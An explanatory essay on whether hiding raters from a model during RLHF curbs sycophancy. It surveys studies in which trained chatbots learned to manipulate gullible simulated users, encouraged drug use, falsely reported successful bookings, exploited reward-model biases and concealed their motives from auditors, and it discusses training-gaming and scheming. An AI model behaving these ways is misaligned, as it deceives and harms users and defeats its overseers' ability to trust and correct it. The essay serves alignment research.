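# Why hiding individual raters from an AI model leaves the biases raters share

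## How ratings train a model, and what hiding the rater removes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its answers. Developers use it to turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The people who give the opinions are called raters, though an AI judge can do the same job. All the raters whose judgements are used in one training run make up the rater pool. Models trained this way often show sycophancy, a side effect that researchers have studied for several years. They agree with users, flatter them or validate them when the facts or sound judgement call for something else.

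One proposed safeguard is to hide the rater, which means withholding from the model, during training, any information about who will rate an answer and what that person believes. Without that information, the model cannot tailor an answer to a conservative rater, for example. But raters may also share tastes, and a model can appeal to those without information about individual raters. How much the safeguard helps depends on how much of the bias comes from tailoring answers to individuals and how much comes from appealing to shared tastes.

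### From comparisons to a reward

A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices as preference data. People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

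The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out in a form equivalent to this:

P(y beats y′ on prompt x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, r. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If y's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it is three points higher, about 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

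Then comes the training of the assistant itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also hold the assistant fairly close to the version they started from. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old model's. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. With a large β the model chases reward hard, and with a small one it stays near its starting point.

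The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the rater. If one rater loves an answer and another dislikes it, the reward model still gives that answer a single score, so an ordinary reward model already partly hides individual raters. Shapira and colleagues accordingly treat the learned reward as reflecting the preferences of the whole population of raters, and any consistent bias in it as a trace of a bias in their feedback.

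Even when the rater's identity is hidden, the prompt can contain clues about the rater if the same person wrote it, a set-up called author-coupled rating. A reward model can then learn that people who write in a certain way prefer certain kinds of answers.

### Why anyone would hide the rater

Part of the reason is that nobody wants an assistant that gives each person a different version of the facts. A further reason comes from work on whether advanced AI systems might deceive the people who train them. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company using human feedback to train a very capable model on a wide range of tasks. The human evaluators make systematic mistakes. Whenever they believe something false and the model has the correct answer, they rate the honest answer lower than the one they already believe. Cotra gives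 the historical example of the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model had inferred that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get better ratings by lying about it, or at least by presenting it gently.

Over many tasks, the model also learns from the feedback what evaluators look for, what they fail to understand and which cognitive biases they have. Cotra compares the model to an English student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the marking. She argues that the highest-scoring strategy is "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it and knowingly setting their intentions aside when these conflict with looking good.

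Carlsmith (2023) builds on this idea in *Scheming AIs*. He uses the term "training-gamers" for models that understand the process that rewards them and aim to do well by it, like engineers who work for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. Schemers are training-gamers that do this to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25 per cent for goal-directed models that understand their own situation and are trained with ordinary methods.

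Sycophancy is much simpler than scheming, and a model can learn a habit of agreeing without representing a rater at all. But the two are connected, because scheming requires a model to understand its overseers, and rewarding a model for pleasing particular evaluators gives it practice at that. Karnofsky (2023) states explicitly in *3 levels of threat obfuscation* that errors in the labels directly favour the training game over the behaviour developers intended.

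In 2022 it was a thought experiment that models might reason about whatever is scoring them, but there is now some evidence that they do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The model's written reasoning increasingly discussed rewards, grading and oversight. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it remarked that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also studied o3 and found that its behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed the grader would reward, though their grader is an automated process. Both results support the general worry about models that model their overseers,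 but neither shows a model picking out individual human raters and catering to them.

The idea of withholding such knowledge from a model predates this evidence. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, makes an early case for AI that does not model people. It distinguishes what people would want on reflection from proxies for it, such as their approval or what looks good to them in the time they have. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) later asked whether a model that could not predict its raters would answer honestly instead.

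He mostly opposed the idea. Some information always leaks, he argued, because anything people make gives hints about how they think. Training a model to answer questions also teaches it a good deal about how the questioners see the world, whatever else the developers withhold. He distrusted any scheme whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, which he likened to "security through obscurity". Cotra adds the commercial objection that censoring every clue would make the model far less useful. Carlsmith also doubts that leaks can be prevented, but he is less dismissive. He thinks it is worth trying to keep models from learning about their own situation where possible, since some valuable work, such as coding, may not require much of that knowledge.

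These objections bite hardest against hiding humanity in general. Hiding who will rate one particular answer is a smaller job, and a developer can do much of it by leaving out names and profiles. Whether a model could work out the rater anyway is a question one can test. Atla, in *Inferring the overseer*, describes a design for doing so with AI judges. The experimenter runs parallel conversations in which the model gets true information about its judge, false information or none, and asks it to guess who is judging. With N possible judges, a hit rate above 1/N means that something is leaking. If the model also scores better with true information than with false, it is exploiting what it knows. Atla, which builds AI judges, published the design without results. (There is an opposite school of thought, too: Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe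 the grader to the model on purpose.)

### Identity, opinions and the user's own view

Hiding the rater, in the full sense, means hiding both the rater's identity and the rater's opinions. The identity is whatever marks the rater out as one individual, such as a name or an account number. The opinions are what that person believes and likes. Either can be visible without the other. An anonymous profile ("votes Green, hates long answers") reveals opinions but no identity, while a bare account number reveals nothing useful until the model has had feedback on many answers from the same account.

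Hiding the rater does not hide views that the user states in the prompt. In many set-ups, the user and the rater are different people. If a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model has to read that false belief to answer the question.

Tests of sycophancy vary the user's view. In the common template, as Shapira and colleagues describe it, researchers ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again with a mistaken belief added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user waits for the model's answer, then objects and asks whether it is sure. Neither version mentions the rater's name or politics, so even if a developer hid every rater perfectly, the model would still have all the information it needs to fail the test.

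Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why a rater who is not the user would reward agreement with the user. The agreeing answer may feel kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may hold the same misconception and prefer the answer that matches it. If the rater's misconception causes much of the bias, the bias should be worst under author-coupled rating, where the mistaken user is also the rater. They therefore conjecture that author-coupled training yields more sycophantic models than training with independent raters, but they do not test it.

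If the kindness explanation is right, hiding the rater changes little, because the model can tell from the prompt alone whom to be kind to. If the misconception explanation is right, the effect depends on how common the misconception is, because a model that cannot see what its rater believes can still guess what most people believe.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

A little algebra makes the argument exact. Suppose that rater i gives answer y a numerical score, and split the score like this:

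score_i(y) = q(y) + b(y) + p_i(y)

Here q is the quality of the answer, meaning the score an ideal judge would give it. A rater's error is their score minus q. The shared bias b is the average error across the rater pool on that answer, and the personal bias p_i is the rest of rater i's error. Because b is the average error, the personal biases on any answer average to zero by definition, with no assumption about human nature.

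To maximize its score, a model given the identity of rater i picks the answer with the highest q + b + p_i. A model without information about the rater can only maximize its average score over the pool. The personal terms cancel in that average, so it picks the answer with the highest q + b. Hiding the rater therefore removes p_i from the target but leaves b.

Suppose three raters score a model's replies to a user who has said something false. The model can correct the user or agree, with or without bullet points. A correction has quality 3 and agreement has quality 2, and bullet points don't affect quality. Every rater adds 1.5 for agreement. Rater 1 also adds 2 for bullet points, rater 2 subtracts 2 for them, and rater 3 has no preference.

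| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correction, bullets | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement, plain | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agreement, bullets | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A model that is given the rater's identity gets 5.5 from rater 1 by agreeing with bullets, and 3.5 from each of the other two by agreeing without them (rater 3 accepts either format). Its average is 12.5 / 3, or about 4.17, while a model without the rater's identity can average at most 3.5. Hiding the rater therefore removes the whole gain of about 0.67 points an answer. But agreement still beats correction by 3.5 to 3, so the model without the rater's identity still tells the user what the user wanted to hear. If the raters compared answers instead of scoring them, agreement would win about 62 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

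The gain from knowing the rater can never be negative, since choosing the best answer for each person separately cannot average less than choosing one answer for everybody. That is the sense in which hiding the rater really does help with the worry about scheming: it cancels a standing payment for telling raters apart. It does not cancel the payment for knowing what people in general fall for. (It also has a cost. If rater 1 honestly reads bullet lists more easily, "bias" is an unkind word for it, and the lost points include some good service.)

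Harris and colleagues draw a similar distinction between scattered and systematic errors, based on what models learn. They argue that a model can sometimes learn the intended behaviour despite scattered errors in its feedback, because that behaviour is a simpler fit to the data than the errors are. When errors are systematic, a crude rule such as "agree with the user" may predict much of the feedback, and training is then likely to instil it, as in their leading example, sycophancy.

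### A few raters can be enough

A "shared" bias here is an average, so most raters may not have it. Suppose that nine out of ten raters judge on quality alone, and the tenth adds 15 points for agreement. The average bonus for agreement is again 1.5 points, so the shared bias is the same as before, although only one rater favors agreement.

In this case hiding the rater does harm. A model that could tell the ten raters apart would correct nine of them and flatter the tenth, for an average quality of 2.9. A model that cannot tell them apart gets an average score of 3.5 for agreeing and 3 for correcting, so it agrees with all ten, and the average quality is only 2. One experiment tested pools with a few very susceptible members, using simulated users of whom two per cent were open to manipulation.

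How much this happens depends on the form of the ratings. On an open-ended numerical scale, one enthusiast can outweigh nine moderate raters. In a comparison, each rater gets one vote. With the same ten raters and the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement would win only about 34 per cent of comparisons, and the correction would keep the higher reward. The enthusiast changes the outcome only when the others are nearly indifferent. If the correction were better by 0.2 points instead of 1, agreement would win 50.5 per cent of the time. Comparisons therefore protect fairly well against strong biases held by a minority, but hardly at all against a mild bias that nearly everyone has.

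All of these numbers are invented. In the three-rater example, agreement wins because its bonus of 1.5 exceeds the one-point gap in quality. With a bonus of 0.9, correction would have won by 3 to 2.9, and hiding the raters would have left no problem. Only data on real raters can show how large the bonus is in practice. Even a modest bonus could matter, because optimisation pressure can magnify a small lean in the reward into a large change in behaviour. However, Shapira and colleagues say that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after training on preferences, so a good part of it may have been there before any rater gave an opinion.

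## Simulated users, of whom two per cent can be manipulated

An experiment with simulated users gives a rough idea of how much a model gains from information about a rater. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the reactions of its users, who were played by language models. This is author-coupled rating, since the user who writes the message also scores the reply. Developers have reasons to train this way, because thumbs-up clicks are free and track what customers like.

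The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round it held a large number of conversations, and another language model took the user's side and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, then made replies of the liked kind more probable and replies of the disliked kind less so. The updated model went into the next round, until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations were of four kinds:

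| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
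| Political questions | Asks for an opinion in words that hint at their own | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

### When every user rewards bad answers

In the first runs all the users were what the researchers call "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a better rating from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, even though the starting model behaved well in most of these conversations and the training could only choose among replies the model produced. One user was a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after a heroin overdose and was nervous about a critic's visit. The trained model told him that a small hit was a great idea. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of them about three times the size of Llama, also became harmful.

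None of this required the model to tell one user from another. This is clearest in the booking conversations, where no user could see the error message, so the lie worked on everybody. In the political conversations, the model needed the user's opinion, but it could read that in the question. Users share these biases, so the biases would have remained even if a developer had withheld every name and profile.

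### When two per cent do

People in therapy conversations probably don't all want to hear that their worst idea is a good one, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others who preferred honest advice. Each conversation now came with a memory field, like the notes that commercial chatbots keep on their customers, listing the user's age, job, history and character traits. The traits of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested independence.

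When only 2 per cent of the simulated users could be manipulated, the model learned to treat those users badly and everyone else normally. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo send the same message asking for help after shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. If the notes describe Mateo as willing to explore the roots of his anger, the model offers to explore them with him. If they describe him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model blames his staff and family and advises him to yell more often.

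The published ratings show how little the model stood to gain on average. Before training, gameable users gave it 4.3 out of 10 and the others gave it 6.79. A model trained on gameable users alone got 8.61 from gameable users but only 1.42 from the others. Now imagine a model that switches perfectly between the original behaviour and the harmful one. In a pool with 2 per cent gameable users it would average

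0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 6.79 ≈ 6.83,

while the original behaviour averages 6.74. Telling the users apart is therefore worth about 0.09 points a conversation. The model learned to do it anyway, probably because the gain is concentrated: it comes to 4.3 points in each conversation with a gameable user and nothing elsewhere. Turning ratings into thumbs may have helped too. Only the extremes counted, and gameable users who got honest advice gave unusually low ratings, so they could have supplied far more than 2 per cent of the training examples. (The real model was less than perfect. It got 6.5 from gameable users, about half of the possible gain.)

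With the rater hidden, the model could not have told users apart. Judging by the same figures, it would have averaged about 1.56 if it gave everyone the harmful treatment, and far more if it stayed honest with everyone, including the gameable 2 per cent. In the earlier example of one enthusiast among ten raters, hiding the rater did harm because the other nine objected only mildly. Here the majority objects strongly, and because the scale stops at 10, a few people can raise the average only so much.

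That protection depends on how many gameable users there are. If their share is g, the harmful and the original behaviour earn the same when

8.61g + 1.42(1 − g) = 4.3g + 6.79(1 − g),

which gives a g of about 0.55. Above that share, a model that cannot tell users apart scores higher by validating everyone, including people who would have preferred the truth.

This calculation uses published averages and considers only two ways of behaving, though a real model might behave in some intermediate way. Testing it would require a run with the same users and every cue removed, which Williams and colleagues did not do. They do note that when a model cannot tell whether a user is gameable, the expected reward for harmful behaviour depends on how common such users are.

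They also tried weaker cues, in pools where half of the users were gameable:

- In one version the memory field gave away only a favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- With no memory field but fairly obvious differences in the users' opening messages, it again learned faster.
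- When the differences in the opening messages were subtle, the model struggled to tell users apart from one message, but found it easier once it had seen a reply.
- When the opening messages were identical, only the user's later reply could help. The model still learned the harmful behaviour, though it often misjudged who was who.

In the last two versions, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, as did 20 per cent of those with other users. Across the whole pool that is 47.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that perfect targeting would produce. Weakening the cues therefore removed little of the harm and shifted some of it onto users who had not rewarded it. A developer who deletes the profile but leaves the conversation should expect something similar, at least in a pool with this many gameable users.

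All of these users were language models following instructions about what to like. The researchers say testing real people would have been very expensive and ethically doubtful, and they admit some of the settings are unrealistic (the booking tool, for example, always fails). They argue the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback like this. That seems plausible, but the experiment cannot measure how large that fraction is.

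### Why the usual tests missed it

The researchers then gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy. One is a quiz, built on the template described earlier, that measures how far the user's hints shift the model's accuracy. In the other, the model gives feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics, with and without a remark such as "I really like the argument", and the score measures how far the tone shifts. By these measures, training with 2 per cent gameable users had almost no effect on the model. It scored 0.13 on the quiz, against 0.14 before training, and 0.30 on the feedback test, against 0.31.

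The test questions have no memory field, so nothing in them shows that the user can be manipulated. Hiding the rater could therefore prevent harm to particular people without changing the scores on such tests.

The tests also missed harmful behaviour that was widespread. The model trained only on gameable users encouraged harmful urges in therapy conversations generally, yet its score rose only to 0.21 on the quiz test and stayed at 0.31 on the feedback test. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into its training, the scores fell to 0.06 and 0.24, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly changed.

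The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. In a version with 10 per cent gameable users, the researchers asked the model to explain its goals in a private scratchpad before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote openly about exploiting someone's weakness. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but they fit the idea that it can learn to target people without explicitly planning to.

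### What raters give away

Most preference data has come from paid annotators, not from users. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be exploitable too, since they also see only part of what a model does. Wen and colleagues' work on convincing wrong answers offers some early evidence of this from human evaluators. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can use only the kinds of gaming that work on average across all annotators. They did not test this reasoning with an experiment on annotators.

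Their one main exception is for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as in a set-up that Anthropic described in 2022. In 2026, several groups have tested whether AI models can work out who wrote a text, and their tests have made it clearer how much such conversations reveal about the rater.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 per cent of about 15,000 peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, none of which had ever been public. For comments by very active Reddit users, it gave the right username 69 per cent of the time. But this works only if the model has encountered the author's writing before. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer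 than 2 per cent of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reports the same limit in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not name friends of hers who publish little, though it sometimes guessed other people from the same circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a similar success with a passage from Tom Chivers's 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

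Few paid raters are likely to have a large body of published work, and people's messages to chatbots are usually short. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to match anonymous chats to users' earlier ones. They linked at least one chat to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10 per cent of general chatbot users. They wrongly matched no more than 10 per cent of strangers. Rewriting the messages to disguise their style did little to prevent matches. The matching relied on a stored record of who had written what. A chat model has no access to such a record when it answers, though repeated training with the same raters might teach it something comparable.

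Subject matter, like style, can identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents transcripts of interviews in which an AI had asked scientists about their work. The agents correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could check by hand. But the agents could search the web, and a model in ordinary preference training usually cannot.

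A model can tailor its answers to a user without knowing the user's name. The favourite-colour experiment worked because a colour sorted users into two groups that rewarded different things, and tone, vocabulary or politics could do the same for real raters. The low success rates for unpublished writers are therefore only partly reassuring. The simplest remedy is to have people rate answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, so that any clues in the prompt are about the writer rather than the rater.

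There is some evidence that models treat users differently when they recognise them. In a study posted on the research group Transluce's blog in 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, Claude's grades for sample answers fell by 0.11 points out of 10, and its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points. These average effects are small, but the effects were much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users. Claude's visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1 per cent of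 trials, so someone reading it would usually have missed the effect.

Harsher grades and lower confidence do not look much like flattery. These users also gave no ratings, so Claude had nothing to gain from treating them differently. The experiment does not show whether a model would use the same ability to please a rater it recognised.

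## Two experiments on what a model knows about its graders

A developer can also describe the rater to the model instead of hiding the rater. Harris and colleagues call their version evaluation-conditioned training. Every training prompt opens with a label that describes the grader, including its faults. After training, the developer replaces that label with one describing a grader without those faults. If the model has learned to give each grader what that grader rewards, the new label should produce honest answers, even though no such grader was used in training.

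They tested this on a very small problem, checking sums. The grader is a formula, so what a model gains from knowing its grader, and what it faces when it doesn't, can be calculated exactly.

### A grader that pays for wrong agreement

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A user gives it a sum of two one-digit numbers and an answer, and asks whether the answer is right. The model may reply only "You are correct" or "You are incorrect". Half of the users' answers are right, and the rest are off by one, two or three. The reward depends on a number s, the grader's suggestibility:

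| The user's answer is | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

A grader with s = 0 gives no reward for wrong agreement, while one with s = 1.5 rewards it 1.5 times as much as a correction. During training, s varied randomly from question to question, with every value between 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely.

Suppose that the model cannot see s and thinks there is a chance p that the user is right. The average of s is 1. The average of "1 or s, whichever is larger" is 1.125, because half of the time it equals 1 and the other half it averages 1.25. The model can therefore expect

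"correct": 1.125p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 0.125p

"incorrect": 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Agreement scores higher by 1.125p. The two replies score the same only if the model is certain that the user is wrong, so a model that is 95 per cent sure of a mistake still scores higher by telling the user that the answer is right.

A model that can see s can follow a more sensible rule, at least with strict graders. For s up to 1, agreeing scores higher only when p is above (1 − s)/(2 − s). At s = 0, that means agreeing only when the user is more likely right than wrong, which is honest. At s = 0.5, the user's chance of being right only has to exceed one in three, and at s = 1, any chance above zero is enough. Above s = 1, agreeing scores higher even when the user is certain to be wrong.

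The split into quality, shared bias and personal bias fits the wrong sums. Correcting the user has quality 1 and agreeing has quality 0. The shared bias towards agreeing is 1, the average of s, and the personal biases range from −0.5 to 0.5. Hiding the grader removes the personal biases but leaves the shared bias, which exactly cancels the quality advantage of correcting the user.

That exact balance comes from the range of s that Harris and colleagues chose. If s had run from 0 to 1, its average would have been 0.5, and a model that couldn't see s would do best to correct the user unless it put the chance that the user was right at one in three or more. So hiding the grader doesn't necessarily make a model sycophantic, and here too the outcome depends on the average of the pool.

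Seeing s helps the model only slightly. A model that never misjudged a sum would earn 1.125 per question if it could see s and 1.0625 if it couldn't, a difference of about 6 per cent.

### What the labels changed

Harris and colleagues trained three versions of the model. The first got no label. The second got a true label giving the grader's suggestibility as a percentage, from 33 (s = 0.5) to 100 (s = 1.5). The third got the same kind of label, shuffled so that it carried no information, to check that the extra text alone did not help. They then told the second version that the grader's suggestibility was 0 per cent, lower than any value in its training.

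| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| True labels, then a strict grader | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The two figures for the model before training add up to 100, so the false agreement rate is probably a percentage of all questions. Since only half of the users' answers were wrong, the model must have endorsed about 95 per cent of the wrong ones. With true labels and a strict grader, that share falls to about 43 per cent.

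The model was already sycophantic before it was trained with a hidden grader, and it remained so afterward. This is roughly what the calculation predicts, because the reward gave the model no incentive to start correcting people. Since the model didn't begin honest, we can't tell from this experiment whether a hidden but biased grader would make an honest model sycophantic.

The 21.6 per cent is also an average of two very different outcomes. Harris and colleagues ran each version nine times, changing only the random seed. With true labels, six runs learned to follow the label and three kept agreeing. If those three stayed near the starting level, the six successful runs averaged about 9 per cent. The method made a large improvement when it worked, but it failed in a third of the runs on one-digit addition.

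Two details of the set-up make the result look a little better than it is. During training, the researchers tested the model every 50 steps with a label for s = 0.25, also stricter than any in the training data, and used the results to choose which snapshot to keep. There are also only 81 ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9, so most of the test questions must have appeared in training, though without the strict label.

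### What a label can do that hiding cannot

When the prompt accurately labels the grader, the model can learn that agreeing with a wrong claim is rewarded because this grader is lenient. The developer can later remove the effect of that leniency by changing the label. If the grader is hidden, there is no label to change, and the model learns from the average reward without any information about which part of it came from bias.

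The drawback is that the model learns to tailor its answers to the grader, which hiding the rater is meant to prevent. When Harris and colleagues varied the label after training, false agreement rose as the label described a more lenient grader, while the models trained with no labels or shuffled ones agreed about as often whatever the label was. This habit does no harm while the developer writes the label and always writes "strict", but a model that has it may also respond to other text. In Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, the notes about each user's character worked much like a suggestibility label, and the chatbot used them to choose whom to mislead.

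The method also needs labels that describe the grader's faults correctly. Here the experimenters had invented the fault and knew s exactly. With human raters, somebody has to discover the shared bias first. Harris and colleagues accept that labels will sometimes be wrong and that the model may learn from the errors in them. They reply that describing accurately how one gives feedback is easier than giving the feedback one would like to give. This is plausible for a well-known fault, such as favoring long answers. It doesn't help with a false belief that the raters and the developer share, because nobody would think to put it on the label.

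Another worry is that a model might treat the label only as a clue to which of its real graders is grading. A label for a perfect grader would then match none of them, and the model could ignore it. Harris and colleagues are unsure, but they expect models to take even hypothetical graders fairly seriously, since a label is often the best information a model has.

Their other experiment, on political writing, gives some idea of how much of a bias a label can remove. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to imitate answers written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the writers at each position, who did well on prompts from their own side and badly on prompts from the other. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, "UNBIASED", and tested it on 1,350 pairs of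 prompts arguing opposite sides of a topic. It treated both sides alike in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. Before any of this training, the same model had scored 82 per cent, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore recovered a bit less than half of the even-handedness that the model lost by training on biased data. Another Claude model did the scoring and might have favoured writing that resembled its own, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a guide to direction only.

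The unlabelled model came out lopsided even though the four positions were symmetrical, probably because it learned by imitation. Opposite biases cancel when a model is trained to maximize an average score, but a model that copies a mixed set of writers can reproduce one writer's slant in one answer and another's in the next.

### Fifty-two invented biases

A suggestibility label gives the model information about the grader of one answer. A model can also have information about graders in general, which hiding the individual rater doesn't remove. A good test of whether this general information is enough to produce sycophancy would use a model that has learned what graders as a class like but has no information about any individual grader.

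Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar model, though the company built it to practice finding hidden motives. The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models might have. In this fiction, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and to Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid. They give lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

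The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on documents that described the biases as fact. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit some of the biases. They also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize revealing them.

The finished model exploited biases that this training had never rewarded. Little else could explain this except the model's belief that reward models like these behaviors, since putting chocolate in an omelette and naming Python variables a certain way are otherwise unrelated. Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

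Evidence from inside the model supports this. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. While the model was writing a recipe, features connected with reward-model biases were active along with the ones for cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, the researchers showed that they were a cause of the chocolate in the recipe.

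An ordinary conversation would not have revealed the model's motive. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. Four teams of auditors who didn't know how the researchers had trained the model looked for the cause. Three found it, largely by discovering the documents in the training data. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to those data. A developer who had not planted the documents would have a harder search.

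### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model that anyone can download. Their training had three stages:

1. The model read the same invented documents about all 52 biases.
2. It wrote several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, sometimes under instructions to maximise the reward model's score. A classifier counted how many biases each answer exploited. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model towards the high ones, with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.
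3. More DPO taught it to hide what it was doing, even under persistent questioning.

For the second stage they held back five biases and tried to filter out every example where one of them was relevant. They then tested those five and five of the 46 biases the model had trained on, using 100 prompts for each. DPO increased the exploitation of both groups, and the concealment training did not undo the increase. The model had already read about all the biases before DPO began, so the extra exploitation of the held-back five came from practice on the others.

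In one published example, the model was asked to explain photosynthesis. It put the efficiency of some plants at 3.5 per cent, added that this was "roughly 1:28 odds", and ended by recommending documentaries.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to copy the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more often than before but the five held-back biases less often. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-back bias was relevant but unused. A model copying those examples would learn not to exploit that bias. DPO trains on the difference between a good answer and a bad one, so the model learns nothing about a bias that neither answer exploits. Copying may therefore have failed more because of the data than because of the method.

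A further test measured more directly whether the model responds to graders' preferences in particular. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models have some preference, such as one for bullet points. Then they asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer used bullet points. In control versions, the preference belonged to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. During training, the gap between how often the original Claude model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed the others' grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model's gap grew only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of preference largely overlapped. Although the spread to held-back biases has appeared in two models, the evidence that a model will act on a new fact about graders comes mostly from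 the Claude model.

### Knowledge without practice

Both of these models had practice at exploiting biases as well as knowledge of them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes training models on documents without such practice. One set of documents described a fictional Claude that tries to maximise its reward and often games its tasks to get it, and another described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained an example of the behaviour.

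The documents changed the models' behaviour slightly. In a Haiku model, the share of responses that gamed the task rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. The researchers also measured political sycophancy by having a user describe their politics and then ask the model for its view. After brief further training in how to format answers, a model trained on documents about the reward-maximising Claude agreed with users more than before, and one trained on documents about the other Claude agreed less.

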